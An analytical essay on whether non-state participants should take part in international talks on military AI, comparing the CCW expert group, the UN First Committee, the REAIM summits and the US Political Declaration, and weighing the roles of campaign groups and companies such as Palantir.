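# Should companies, academics and civil society join states in military AI diplomacy?

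## What rights outsiders can have in military AI talks

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from software that sorts surveillance footage or plans supply runs to weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed parts of the subject for more than a decade, mostly at the United Nations, and since 2023 also at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies, academics and civil society (non-governmental, non-commercial organisations such as campaign groups) attend many of these talks. Their rights differ so much between forums that a proposal to let them "join" means little unless it specifies which rights they would have.

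Outsiders can have five different rights in military AI talks: to attend, to speak, to propose text for the document under discussion, to endorse the finished document, and to help decide whether there is a document at all. Endorsement is a public statement of support and has no legal force. UN bodies use the word "observer" for a participant that attends, and usually speaks, but has no part in the decision.

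The right to decide takes several forms. Under consensus, a text passes only if no state objects, so every state has a veto. Under voting, a majority can adopt a text despite objections. REAIM uses a looser process, in which governments settle a text and each then chooses whether to endorse it. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the first summit but did not endorse its outcome, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, and the other governments issued it anyway.

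The table compares four forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and international security. REAIM has met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023 and asked other states to endorse it.

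| Forum | Attend | Speak | Propose text | Endorse | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group (GGE) | States, international organisations, civil society, academics | States; observers by custom | States; observers comment when the chair consults them | No separate step | The 128 states parties, by consensus |
| First Committee | UN member states; outsiders at informal meetings that the Assembly convenes | UN member states; outsiders at those informal meetings | Member states | Member states, as co-sponsors | Member states, by vote if need be |
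| REAIM | All registered participants; states only at the ministers' roundtable | All groups in open sessions; states only at the roundtable | Governments, after consulting outsiders | States only | Governments settle the text, then each opts in or stays out |
| US Political Declaration | Meetings for endorsing states | Endorsing states | The United States, with comments from other states | States only | The United States launched the text; each state opts in or stays out |

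The common label "state-only" fits the CCW only in the last column of the table. Only the 128 states parties have a say in decisions, but non-governmental groups can attend, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The UN disarmament office's page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* lists civil society and academia among those to whom the meetings are open. The United Nations' *Meetings and Documents* page adds that non-governmental organisations may take part as observers, which leaves room for argument about when they may speak. At the annual CCW meeting in November 2023, Russia argued that observers should speak only in informal mode, as Varella and Acheson report in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* (2023), which implies that observers had been speaking in formal sessions too.

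Observers have also influenced the wording. In January 2026 the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took them through his latest changes to the draft and heard their comments, according to *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian body that diplomats usually count separately from civil society, had more influence. When states disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal" in their description of the weapons, the Red Cross suggested an approach that led to extra wording, so that a weapon would not escape the description merely because its effects were not lethal. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), found wide support for the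 idea, at first even from Israel and the United States. The Red Cross still had no part in the decision. States adopted the group's final report by consensus in September 2026, as a United Nations transcript shows, so the process is better described as "state-decided".

The First Committee differs from the GGE mainly in that no single state can block a decision. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against; under a consensus rule, either could have stopped it. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges, held in Geneva in June 2026, which had no power to adopt anything. Bruun and colleagues note that academia, civil society and industry could participate fully. In its *UNGA 1C80* statement to the Committee, the Government of the Netherlands had proposed this so that outside expertise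 would "guide our future work".

### Who signs the REAIM texts

REAIM has a reputation as the open forum, but the official records of its summit texts show no endorsements by outsiders. The last line of the 2023 Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, which a software company could reasonably read as an offer to sign. The official list of endorsers from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) contains only countries and territories. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), counted only states as endorsers of the Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action. The updated list for the A Coruña summit, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes no company, university or campaign group.

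The wording of the third text, the Pathways to Action, supports the same conclusion. REAIM (2026) calls itself "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative", and its endorsers promise to engage with "our respective national industrial ecosystems". Only a government could use "our" in that phrase. The recommendations are addressed to outsiders, but a firm that agrees with them has no official way to endorse them, and it has made no promise in the text that anyone could later hold it to.

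Governments also did most of the drafting. In July 2022 the Government of the Netherlands told parliament in a letter, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), that it had begun talks with 17 countries on the summit's possible political results. The public invitation to propose sessions came two months later, although the ministers had already consulted companies, academics and campaigners about the aims of the event. In the government's June 2023 *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* letter, the ministers distinguished between the two roles, writing that the Call to Action rested on consultations with states and also reflected conversations with business, academia and civil society. It is hard to judge from that sentence how much it reflected those conversations.

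Outsiders had far more control over the programme. The Government of the Netherlands' *Call for Proposals* (2022) let any organisation bid to run a session at the summit in The Hague, and listed a chance of "impacting the outcome" among the benefits for organisers. External parties ran most of the more than 45 break-out sessions. Ministers and officials from 80 states then held their roundtable behind closed doors.

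### Why the Netherlands and South Korea wanted a mixed forum

The first reason was that the GGE's mandate covers only autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Much military AI does not do this. A program that searches drone footage and gives an analyst a list of suspected command posts may strongly influence who gets attacked, but it falls outside the mandate because a person still orders the strike. Dutch ministers wanted a place to discuss such tools. In the Government of the Netherlands' January 2023 *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* letter, they named data analysis, decision support, intelligence and reconnaissance.

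The July 2022 letter also ruled out decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, which kept the most contested question off the summit's agenda and prevented the summit from competing with the GGE. A Dutch member of parliament, Hammelburg, asked afterwards why the government had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. The ministers answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach, that few states supported negotiating a ban outside the CCW, and that all the major military powers belonged to the CCW (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg*, 2023).

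The second reason was expertise. According to the January 2023 letter, AI is developed largely in the civil sector, so a conversation among states alone would leave out much of the chain that produces it. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told his fellow ministers that, of the 2,000 people at the conference, "we might not know the most of it". He described the ministers as "laypeople" but also "the dealmakers" (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, 2023). His South Korean counterpart, Cho Tae-yul, said in Seoul that the rapid advance of AI calls for governance that can adapt quickly, and that this "cannot be the work of states alone" (*Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, 2024).

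This is a good argument for letting engineers speak and comment on drafts, but it gives no reason to let outsiders decide. It has little bearing on campaign groups, whose claim to a place rests more on the people the weapons might harm. In pairing laypeople with dealmakers, Hoekstra assumes that the two jobs stay separate.

The third reason was momentum. Just Security describes REAIM as a Dutch attempt to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and put fresh energy into rule-making among states. Dutch officials spoke more carefully about the Geneva talks. They acknowledged that decision-making in the CCW was "complex" but insisted that they still worked within it. They planned for a summit to raise the subject with ministers, build a common understanding and encourage national policies, with international agreements to come later. The Government of the Netherlands' *National contribution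 to SG report* (2025) calls REAIM an "incubator". Some of this work carried over to the UN, where the Netherlands and South Korea went on to sponsor the General Assembly's 2024 and 2025 resolutions on military AI.

According to Bruun and colleagues, some contributors to the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI thought that initiatives outside the UN were useful but risked fragmentation and could undermine "more inclusive" multilateral efforts. These critics use "inclusive" to mean that every state takes part, whereas REAIM's organisers, as in the Dutch statements, use it to mean that companies and campaigners are present. The organisers had not invited Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, to a forum where Amnesty International could speak. Anyone designing a forum therefore has to decide separately which states and which outsiders to admit.

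### The American declaration

At the same summit in The Hague, Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary for arms control, introduced the Political Declaration as an American text on which Washington would seek comments from other states. Its 12 guidelines were in line with principles that the United States and NATO had already adopted. States would review whether systems complied with international law, build in safeguards, keep appropriate human judgement over the systems, and put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses such as weapons. They would also describe their commitment in public and encourage others to follow.

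Just Security judged the Declaration more specific and more ambitious than the Call to Action. Endorsers of the Call to Action invited states to develop national strategies and share good practice, while endorsers of the Declaration accepted guidelines for how their own armed forces should behave. But the United States was largely writing down its existing policy, which is easier than finding wording that dozens of governments, including China, can accept. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that closed drafting produces stronger texts.

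In November 2023 the U.S. State Department released a revised version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), with ten measures and 45 endorsing states besides the United States. It was shorter and left out the February version's clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Their first plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Austria wants binding rules on autonomous weapons and had stayed out of the Call to Action a year before, but the American text's lack of a role for outsiders did not keep it from taking part.

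Only states endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* because its measures are instructions that governments give to their own forces. A university, for example, cannot put a general in charge of approving a weapon. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies the Declaration as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

Critics objected that the commitments were voluntary, that one military power had written them, and that nobody outside government had a seat. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the commitments in the responsible-AI initiatives weak and lacking in political vision. Human Rights Watch contrasted both the Dutch and the American initiatives with a statement from Latin American and Caribbean states, issued a week after the summit, that called for a binding treaty. Human rights experts and academics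 also criticized the Call to Action for not being legally binding, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Since neither the open design nor the closed one is binding, the complaint about voluntary commitments is no reason to prefer the open one.

States command armed forces, and only they can order a legal review, train an operator or switch a system off. This seems a good reason to let only states endorse commitments. If an arms maker also endorsed a promise about the chain of command, readers would find it harder to tell who was responsible for what. But the argument applies only to endorsing and deciding, and doesn't rule out consulting outsiders. A defence ministry that promises rigorous testing may depend on a supplier to tell it how a model was trained and where it fails. It would do well to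 hear from that supplier, and from independent specialists, before settling the wording. Washington could have asked for outside comments on the draft without giving up any control over the result.

The Declaration's more serious weakness turned out to be that a single state, the United States, had written it. Just Security reports that by July 2026 the United States had suspended its work on the Declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. REAIM's hosts rotate, and Kenya has announced that it will hold the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. REAIM has probably lasted more because several governments share the work than because companies and campaigners attend. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM take over some of the training and support for other countries once provided under the Declaration. That would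 move work designed for governments into a forum where outsiders run many of the sessions.

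## Whether to open the talks to non-state participants

Non-state participants have taken part in weapons talks for decades, and on balance the results support letting them attend, speak and comment on drafts. But their presence has rarely been enough to produce a strong agreement, and the rule states use to make decisions has had more effect.

One argument for open talks, which the Dutch ministers made for REAIM, is that non-state participants bring expertise. In 2024 Austria reminded other CCW states that the Red Cross and non-governmental groups had been instrumental in creating the convention and its protocols, as Varella reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Another argument is that observers subject governments to scrutiny by recording who objected and to what. Under consensus, a government that blocks a proposal in private may face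 no consequences.

Campaign groups' claim to speak for people whom the weapons might harm is harder to assess, because some of those people have governments at the talks. At the 2024 meeting, Niger spoke as a country affected by weapons that the CCW covers, and Palestine repeated its warning that armies would test AI systems on people in the Global South. Campaign groups probably add most when no government will speak for the victims, such as when the victims' own government is using the weapons.

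One argument for closed talks is that diplomats can speak more candidly. If a diplomat floats a concession in front of campaigners, the press may report it before the ministry at home has approved it. Governments also worry about security, but this is a weak reason to close a forum of 128 states. They will not explain to outsiders how their targeting software fails, but no army would explain this to the diplomats of rival states either. The security argument fits small meetings of allies better. When Palestine blamed AI targeting systems for many of the deaths in Gaza, Israel answered that people handle its identification of targets. Nobody in the room could check that answer, and excluding the observers would not have made it possible to do so.

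The remaining argument, states' legal responsibility for their armed forces, concerns who decides and not who may listen or speak.

### The dispute over when observers may speak

Russia has contested observers' speaking rights in the CCW since 2023. It considers Chapter 10 of the rules of procedure, which provides for observers, to be vague. States confirm the rules by consensus at each annual meeting, so a single state can reopen the question every year.

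In 2023 states held the whole annual meeting informally because Russia objected, and they negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later Russia offered to confirm the rules if each observer organisation spoke only once, informally, after states had finished with every substantive item. Austria replied that states could already raise a point of order against a speaker who strayed. The argument took up almost all the first day, and states again met informally.

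These quarrels made the convention harder to run. In 2026 it was due to hold a Review Conference, a meeting about every five years where states can launch work on new protocols. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, was supposed to nominate the president but had no candidate. Reaching Critical Will found the general reluctance to preside unsurprising after so much procedural blocking. Western states eventually nominated Julian Thöni of Switzerland.

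Thöni handled the preparatory meeting in September without confronting Russia. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia said the confirmation of the rules would be void unless observers spoke only on subjects they specialised in and did not accuse any state. Thöni took note of the remarks, asked whether anyone objected to the rules, and moved on when nobody did. This put Russia's interpretation on record without requiring the other states to accept it.

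This stopped working on 12 and 13 November, when the annual meetings on two existing protocols, which deal with mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Under the new conditions that Løvold (2026) describes in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, observers would speak in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any state reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

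Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would "upend the powers" of the conference president, who normally runs the debate. The United Kingdom said that making observers speak last "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected to the conditions, although it opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a government's attitude to observers does not reliably indicate its attitude to a treaty.

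Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Campaign groups were caught up in a quarrel between governments. A new forum could reduce this risk by setting separate rules for intergovernmental bodies and civil society at the start, with no need to confirm them each year. This might not satisfy Russia, which has also obstructed campaign groups in other disarmament forums, but it would remove the yearly opportunity to block participation.

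Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda on Monday 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report on Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Neither that report nor Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes any agreement on when observers may speak. The dispute will probably return, since states seem to have worked around it by meeting informally.

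### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that the conference open negotiations on a binding protocol, with the negotiations to finish by 2028. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia, the United States and Israel were among the opponents. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal behind closed doors.

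| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
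| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold's newsletter, Spoiler Alert, comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, so its account needs checking. News agencies confirm the main events. On Friday evening The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks were running into overtime, that Russia was among the states holding them up, and that a non-binding deal was under consideration. Reuters described hours of overnight wrangling over a few words. The Associated Press, in Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirmed the verb "elaborate" and the date of 2028. Løvold is the only source for the exact order of the drafts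 and for the report that Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

The privacy of these talks is relevant to the argument from candour. Out of public view, the pro-treaty states gave up one demand after another in a single night, which they might have found harder with campaigners watching. They got an agreement, which a diplomat from one of them told Reuters was "disappointing but could have been much worse". But privacy cannot help a delegate whose government has ruled out a concession. It also did not keep the drafts secret, because Løvold published them, with times, the same day.

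The outcome is a small advance on the GGE's previous task, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Under that mandate, the group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025 and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2025). It finished on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that an agreement was in doubt. States now have to produce the instrument itself, but they have not decided whether it will be binding. Because they must again agree by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block it in 2028, as either could in 2026.

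The GGE's chair had tried a compromise between open and closed drafting by consulting states parties and observers separately. Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the observers' session of January 2026 also included states outside the convention. Separate consultations give diplomats some privacy while still letting outsiders be heard. Human Rights Watch regretted the separation when the chair used it in 2024, and had some reason to, since observers cannot answer a state's objection if they do not hear it.

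### What Russia, China and the Red Cross want

Russia told the CCW in 2024 that existing international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting. A state that wants no new rules has good reason to prefer a forum where it holds a veto. REAIM's organisers left Russia out, and Russia has called the initiative destructive. But at the September preparatory meeting, its delegate accepted that non-governmental bodies could contribute expertise on technical questions. Russia would accept their technical advice but not their criticism, which is difficult to arrange because the same organisation often provides both.

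China's position is less predictable. It wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, and in 2024 it was among the states that considered the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons. Varella also records that China supports negotiating a "concise international legal instrument" once states share an understanding of which weapons it would cover, a condition that could delay negotiations for years. China endorsed REAIM's Call to Action in 2023 but not the Seoul Blueprint in 2024. Companies and campaigners attended both summits, so their presence does not explain the change.

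The Red Cross has asked states to adopt binding rules that ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or that are designed to target people, and that restrict the rest. It cares less about which forum negotiates the rules. Its president and the UN secretary-general described the 2026 Review Conference as the clearest available path to negotiations, but the organisation had also supported the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Austria and New Zealand presented the consultations under that resolution as complementary to the GGE.

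### What changes when states can vote

No single state can veto a General Assembly resolution. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI as a whole, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In it, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect views from states as well as the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. A year later the United States joined Russia in opposing the follow-up, resolution 80/58, but the Assembly still adopted it.

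The United States then stayed away from the Geneva exchanges of June 2026, which the resolution had opened to civil society and industry. The vote had secured a more open meeting than the CCW could hold that year, but the country whose companies build many of the most capable AI systems was absent. The Assembly also kept its large majority on autonomous weapons in autumn 2026, as the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates. None of these resolutions binds any army. A majority can start a discussion or a negotiation, but it cannot make a state join any resulting agreement.

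An older case more clearly separates the effect of the decision rule from that of openness. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The only change was from consensus to voting, since campaigners had no chance to improve the wording in between.

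A single government can also avoid the veto by hosting its own conference. Austria did so in Vienna in April 2024, when representatives of 144 states met campaigners, academics and people from industry to discuss autonomous weapons. Austria closed the meeting with a chair's summary that stressed the urgency of regulation. The chair issued it on its own responsibility, so states could not veto it and were not bound by it.

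In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted the regional conference that produced the Latin American and Caribbean call for a binding treaty. The Red Cross and campaign groups attended. Non-state participants had also attended the REAIM summit in The Hague, but it produced no such call. The outcomes most likely differed because the governments in Costa Rica already largely agreed, while several of those in The Hague opposed a treaty.

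### Landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners' best precedents are the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Both came after CCW talks had disappointed supporters of a ban. The CCW's first Review Conference tightened the rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to agree on a ban by the end of 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in 2007.

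The International Campaign to Ban Landmines took part in the final negotiations in Oslo, where it could speak but not vote. Disagreements could be settled by a two-thirds majority. The United States sought exceptions, failed to get them and withdrew. Members of the same campaign had attended the CCW conference a year earlier, but it did not produce a ban, which suggests that access alone was not enough. In Oslo they had a committed group of governments to work with, and no opponent had a veto.

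Opening the cluster munitions negotiations to non-state participants did affect the treaty's content. Survivors lobbied throughout, and the 2008 treaty requires states to provide medical care, rehabilitation and support to victims in their territory. It sets out these duties in more detail than the mine ban does. This is the best evidence for giving a voice to those harmed, though it concerns the content of a treaty that governments had already decided to make.

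Consensus can also work against the military powers. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have restricted cluster munitions without banning them. About 50 states, many already committed to a ban, blocked it, as campaigners had urged. Dropping the consensus rule would also remove this protection against a bad text.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have not joined either treaty. Even so, members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the threat of war has weakened members' commitment to the treaties. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the mine ban, citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined it.

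Løvold reports that just before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" on these models. It could admit campaigners and would probably produce binding law faster than the CCW. The benefits would be less certain than those of the mine ban, which helped many members directly because they had mines in their own soil. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so at first it would mainly bind governments with few such weapons to give up.

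## Whether to give companies a seat

Companies need separate treatment because they may sell the systems under discussion. Campaign groups and universities can also gain from a summit, through donations or research grants, but a supplier of military AI has more direct ways to profit. It may benefit from a weak rule, from a strict rule that its rivals cannot meet, or from an audience of defence ministers. It may also know things about its product that no other participant knows. A forum should therefore hear companies on questions of fact, under conditions that make it harder to turn that advice into control over the text.

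### Stop Killer Robots' objections to REAIM

In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), the Stop Killer Robots coalition first complained that participants at that year's summit in The Hague had no chance to debate the Call to Action or the American declaration, because both appeared at the closing ceremony. It also objected that both texts went against the growing momentum towards a treaty.

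Before the Seoul summit, the coalition called REAIM "also an industry event" in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), because it would include an exhibition of current and future military technology. The coalition said that firms developing AI weapons would attend and that they had "a vested interest" in seeing armies adopt more of them. It responded to the slogan "Responsible AI for a safer tomorrow" by asking, "safer for whom?" At A Coruña in 2026, its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said that protecting civilians had to come before arms makers' profits and the interests of heavily armed states, according to a Stop Killer Robots press release (2026). She did not ask for the firms to leave, and her own organisation was also attending.

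The Hague summit also had an exhibition. The Dutch government advertised "plenty of space for demonstrations and pitches from the business community" in *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022). It later announced a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where several dozen companies would show products and explain how they worked on responsible AI, according to *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Some exhibits were not weapons. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *REAIM 2023* lists demonstrations by Accenture on analysing mission data and by Brush AI on getting from ethics to technology. But pitches and advice have different purposes, and an official who hears both from the same person on the same day may struggle to separate them.

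The word "responsible" also favours suppliers. *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* (Opinio Juris, 2023) explains that proponents of the term often reason that military AI is here to stay, so states must find ways to use it responsibly. Starting from that premise skips the question of whether an army should buy a given system at all. Several governments, particularly from Latin America and the Caribbean, share part of this unease. At consultations before the 2026 summit, they objected to treating greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI. However, no government appears to have objected publicly to the companies' presence at REAIM. China's preference for the UN, which the South China Morning Post noted in 2023, concerned the choice of forum rather than the companies.

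The most serious objection is that voluntary texts take the place of a treaty. Jessica Dorsey, a law scholar at Utrecht University, said that the Call to Action "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument", according to Courthouse News. Yet the summits did not stop the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted over 80 states that already wanted to negotiate new rules in February 2023, and the proposal for a binding protocol still reached the CCW's Review Conference in 2026. Nobody knows how much more support the proposal would have had without REAIM, but its opponents could veto it at the conference with or without the summits.

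The charge may prove more justified for targeting software, which no treaty talks cover. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states at the UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge, but agreed only that more consultations would be useful. If voluntary guidelines remain the only text on the subject, governments may come to treat them as sufficient.

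### What the companies offer

The case for giving companies a seat is that they know the limits of their systems, they would have to build any safeguards, and rules written without them may be unworkable. Few public statements from companies at REAIM make this case. A Lockheed Martin executive shared a panel in The Hague with Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, but *AI and the military* (Capelouto, 2023) quotes only Callamard. She rejected the idea that engineers could remove bias from such systems and told the panel, "You are creating a technology that can encode biases."

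Alex Karp, the chief executive of the American data-analysis company Palantir, made the argument about safeguards. He said that if AI assisted a decision to strike soldiers close to a school or hospital, the software should let investigators see which data sources and feeds went into the decision, and then break the decision down. Sterling and van den Berg reported for Reuters that he wanted this "mandated by law" and, more importantly, by purchasing rules.

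This advice is useful because it is specific and a buyer can test it by asking a supplier to reconstruct a past decision. Even Stop Killer Robots, which has since raised concerns about Palantir's presence in international forums, had criticised the American declaration for leaving out traceability. But a good record of a strike does not settle whether the strike was lawful, or whether the army should have used the software. A purchasing rule would also favour any company whose product already keeps such records, so officials would need to know whether Palantir's does before adopting Karp's wording.

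Karp used the same appearance to promote Palantir. He told the summit that the ability to identify and implement the right technology "will determine what happens on the battlefield", and that China and Russia fully understood this. According to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*, he also said that militaries without advanced targeting software were handicapped. He had previously said that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, which gave him relevant experience and also helped advertise the company.

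Companies' claim to special knowledge is strongest for training and testing before delivery, but the army may know more afterwards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* recommends that Palantir develop ways to track how customers use its tools, which suggests that the company lacks a full picture. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to play down faults. In a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Palantir accepted that providers of technology for the use of force must understand and confront the ethical problems it raises. Laura Nolan of Stop Killer Robots worries that there is little to make defence firms behave responsibly, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. A statement like Palantir's does not by itself give critics such as Nolan a way to check a company's conduct.

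Officials have argued on the companies' behalf that involving them makes rules more workable. Gosia Loj of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing the frameworks for AI security (Maigné 2025, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*). How far this is true depends on the rule. Before states require armies to log every recommendation that a targeting program makes, they should ask engineers what such a log can capture. A ban on weapons designed to target people needs a precise description of those weapons, which engineers can help write, but the decision to ban them is political.

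Even when companies have a seat, they may not use it. Most of the big technology companies in the military market did not actively take part in the UN exchanges of June 2026, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The official sessions also hardly discussed the companies' role, so critics lost a chance to question them. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) listed demands for companies at that meeting, including that they stop supplying AI for the use of force until states had agreed rules and safeguards. A wider group, including Amnesty International and Access Now, asked them to stop selling or servicing AI for human targeting, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. Companies have little commercial reason to attend and answer such demands,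 so governments may need to make attendance a condition of public contracts if a forum is meant to scrutinise them.

### What UNIDIR heard about industry

Before the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR ran five regional consultations for REAIM's organisers, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. State representatives discussed their policies and their experience of REAIM. People from industry, universities and civil society joined them for a tabletop exercise about a fictional case of buying military AI, using it, and responding when something went wrong. UNIDIR also held a one-day round table for these outside groups, open to officials, in every city except Geneva, where the groups had their own segments during the day.

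In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina reports that round-table participants across the regions thought industry had a decisive role and that governments needed more structured engagement with it. Participants widely saw governments as best placed to set norms, companies to identify technical limits, and civil society and academics to scrutinise progress. They also questioned whether developers knew enough about the legal obligations of the armies they supplied. Large, diversified technology companies often did some work on responsible use, while specialised defence firms might not.

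Participants in the discussions also expressed considerable distrust of companies. They worried that companies would sell the same capability to an adversary, and some suggested contract clauses to prevent this. In the Middle East and West Asia, participants pointed to the growing size and power of large technology companies. Several wanted states to run the tests themselves, or at least approve them, especially when buying from abroad.

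Afina's summary does not give the number of participants who held each view, and it seldom separates company representatives' views from the rest. South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and Microsoft helps support the UNIDIR programme that carried it out. This support is a reason to want the same disclosure from research institutes as from companies, but it does not make the findings wrong, particularly as the summary includes so much criticism of industry.

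Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad. They wanted to know what a supplier could tell them about its tests and data sources, and wanted an international guideline to help them ask. This is good evidence for engaging with industry, but much of it concerns procurement. A defence ministry can demand test results in a contract without giving the seller a role in writing international rules.

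UNIDIR has since gone further. At A Coruña, it and the UN human rights office launched a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies, with collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. They first held a closed-door meeting with industry under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to UNIDIR (2026), collaborators make no binding commitments. Privacy may have helped the companies speak frankly about misuse and gaps in testing, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a company asked for with what the guidelines eventually require.

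At the same summit, industry's language spread well beyond the companies. *Artificial Urgency* (Just Security, 2026) complains that speakers kept promoting "AI solutions" without defining the solution or the problem. The opening panel recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with AI, which would leave less time to check that systems work safely. The article also doubts that AI in general has lived up to its promises. That is hard to maintain given what current models can do, but a capable model can still fail at a job it hasn't been tested for.

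Just Security nevertheless praised the summit's outcome document, which recommends testing and robust procurement. The hype at the summit evidently did not carry over into the document, perhaps partly because governments controlled the drafting.

### Whether employers speak for their staff

A company's representative at a summit speaks for its management, but its engineers may disagree. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. The signatories could not claim to speak for all employees either, since Google had more than 80,000.

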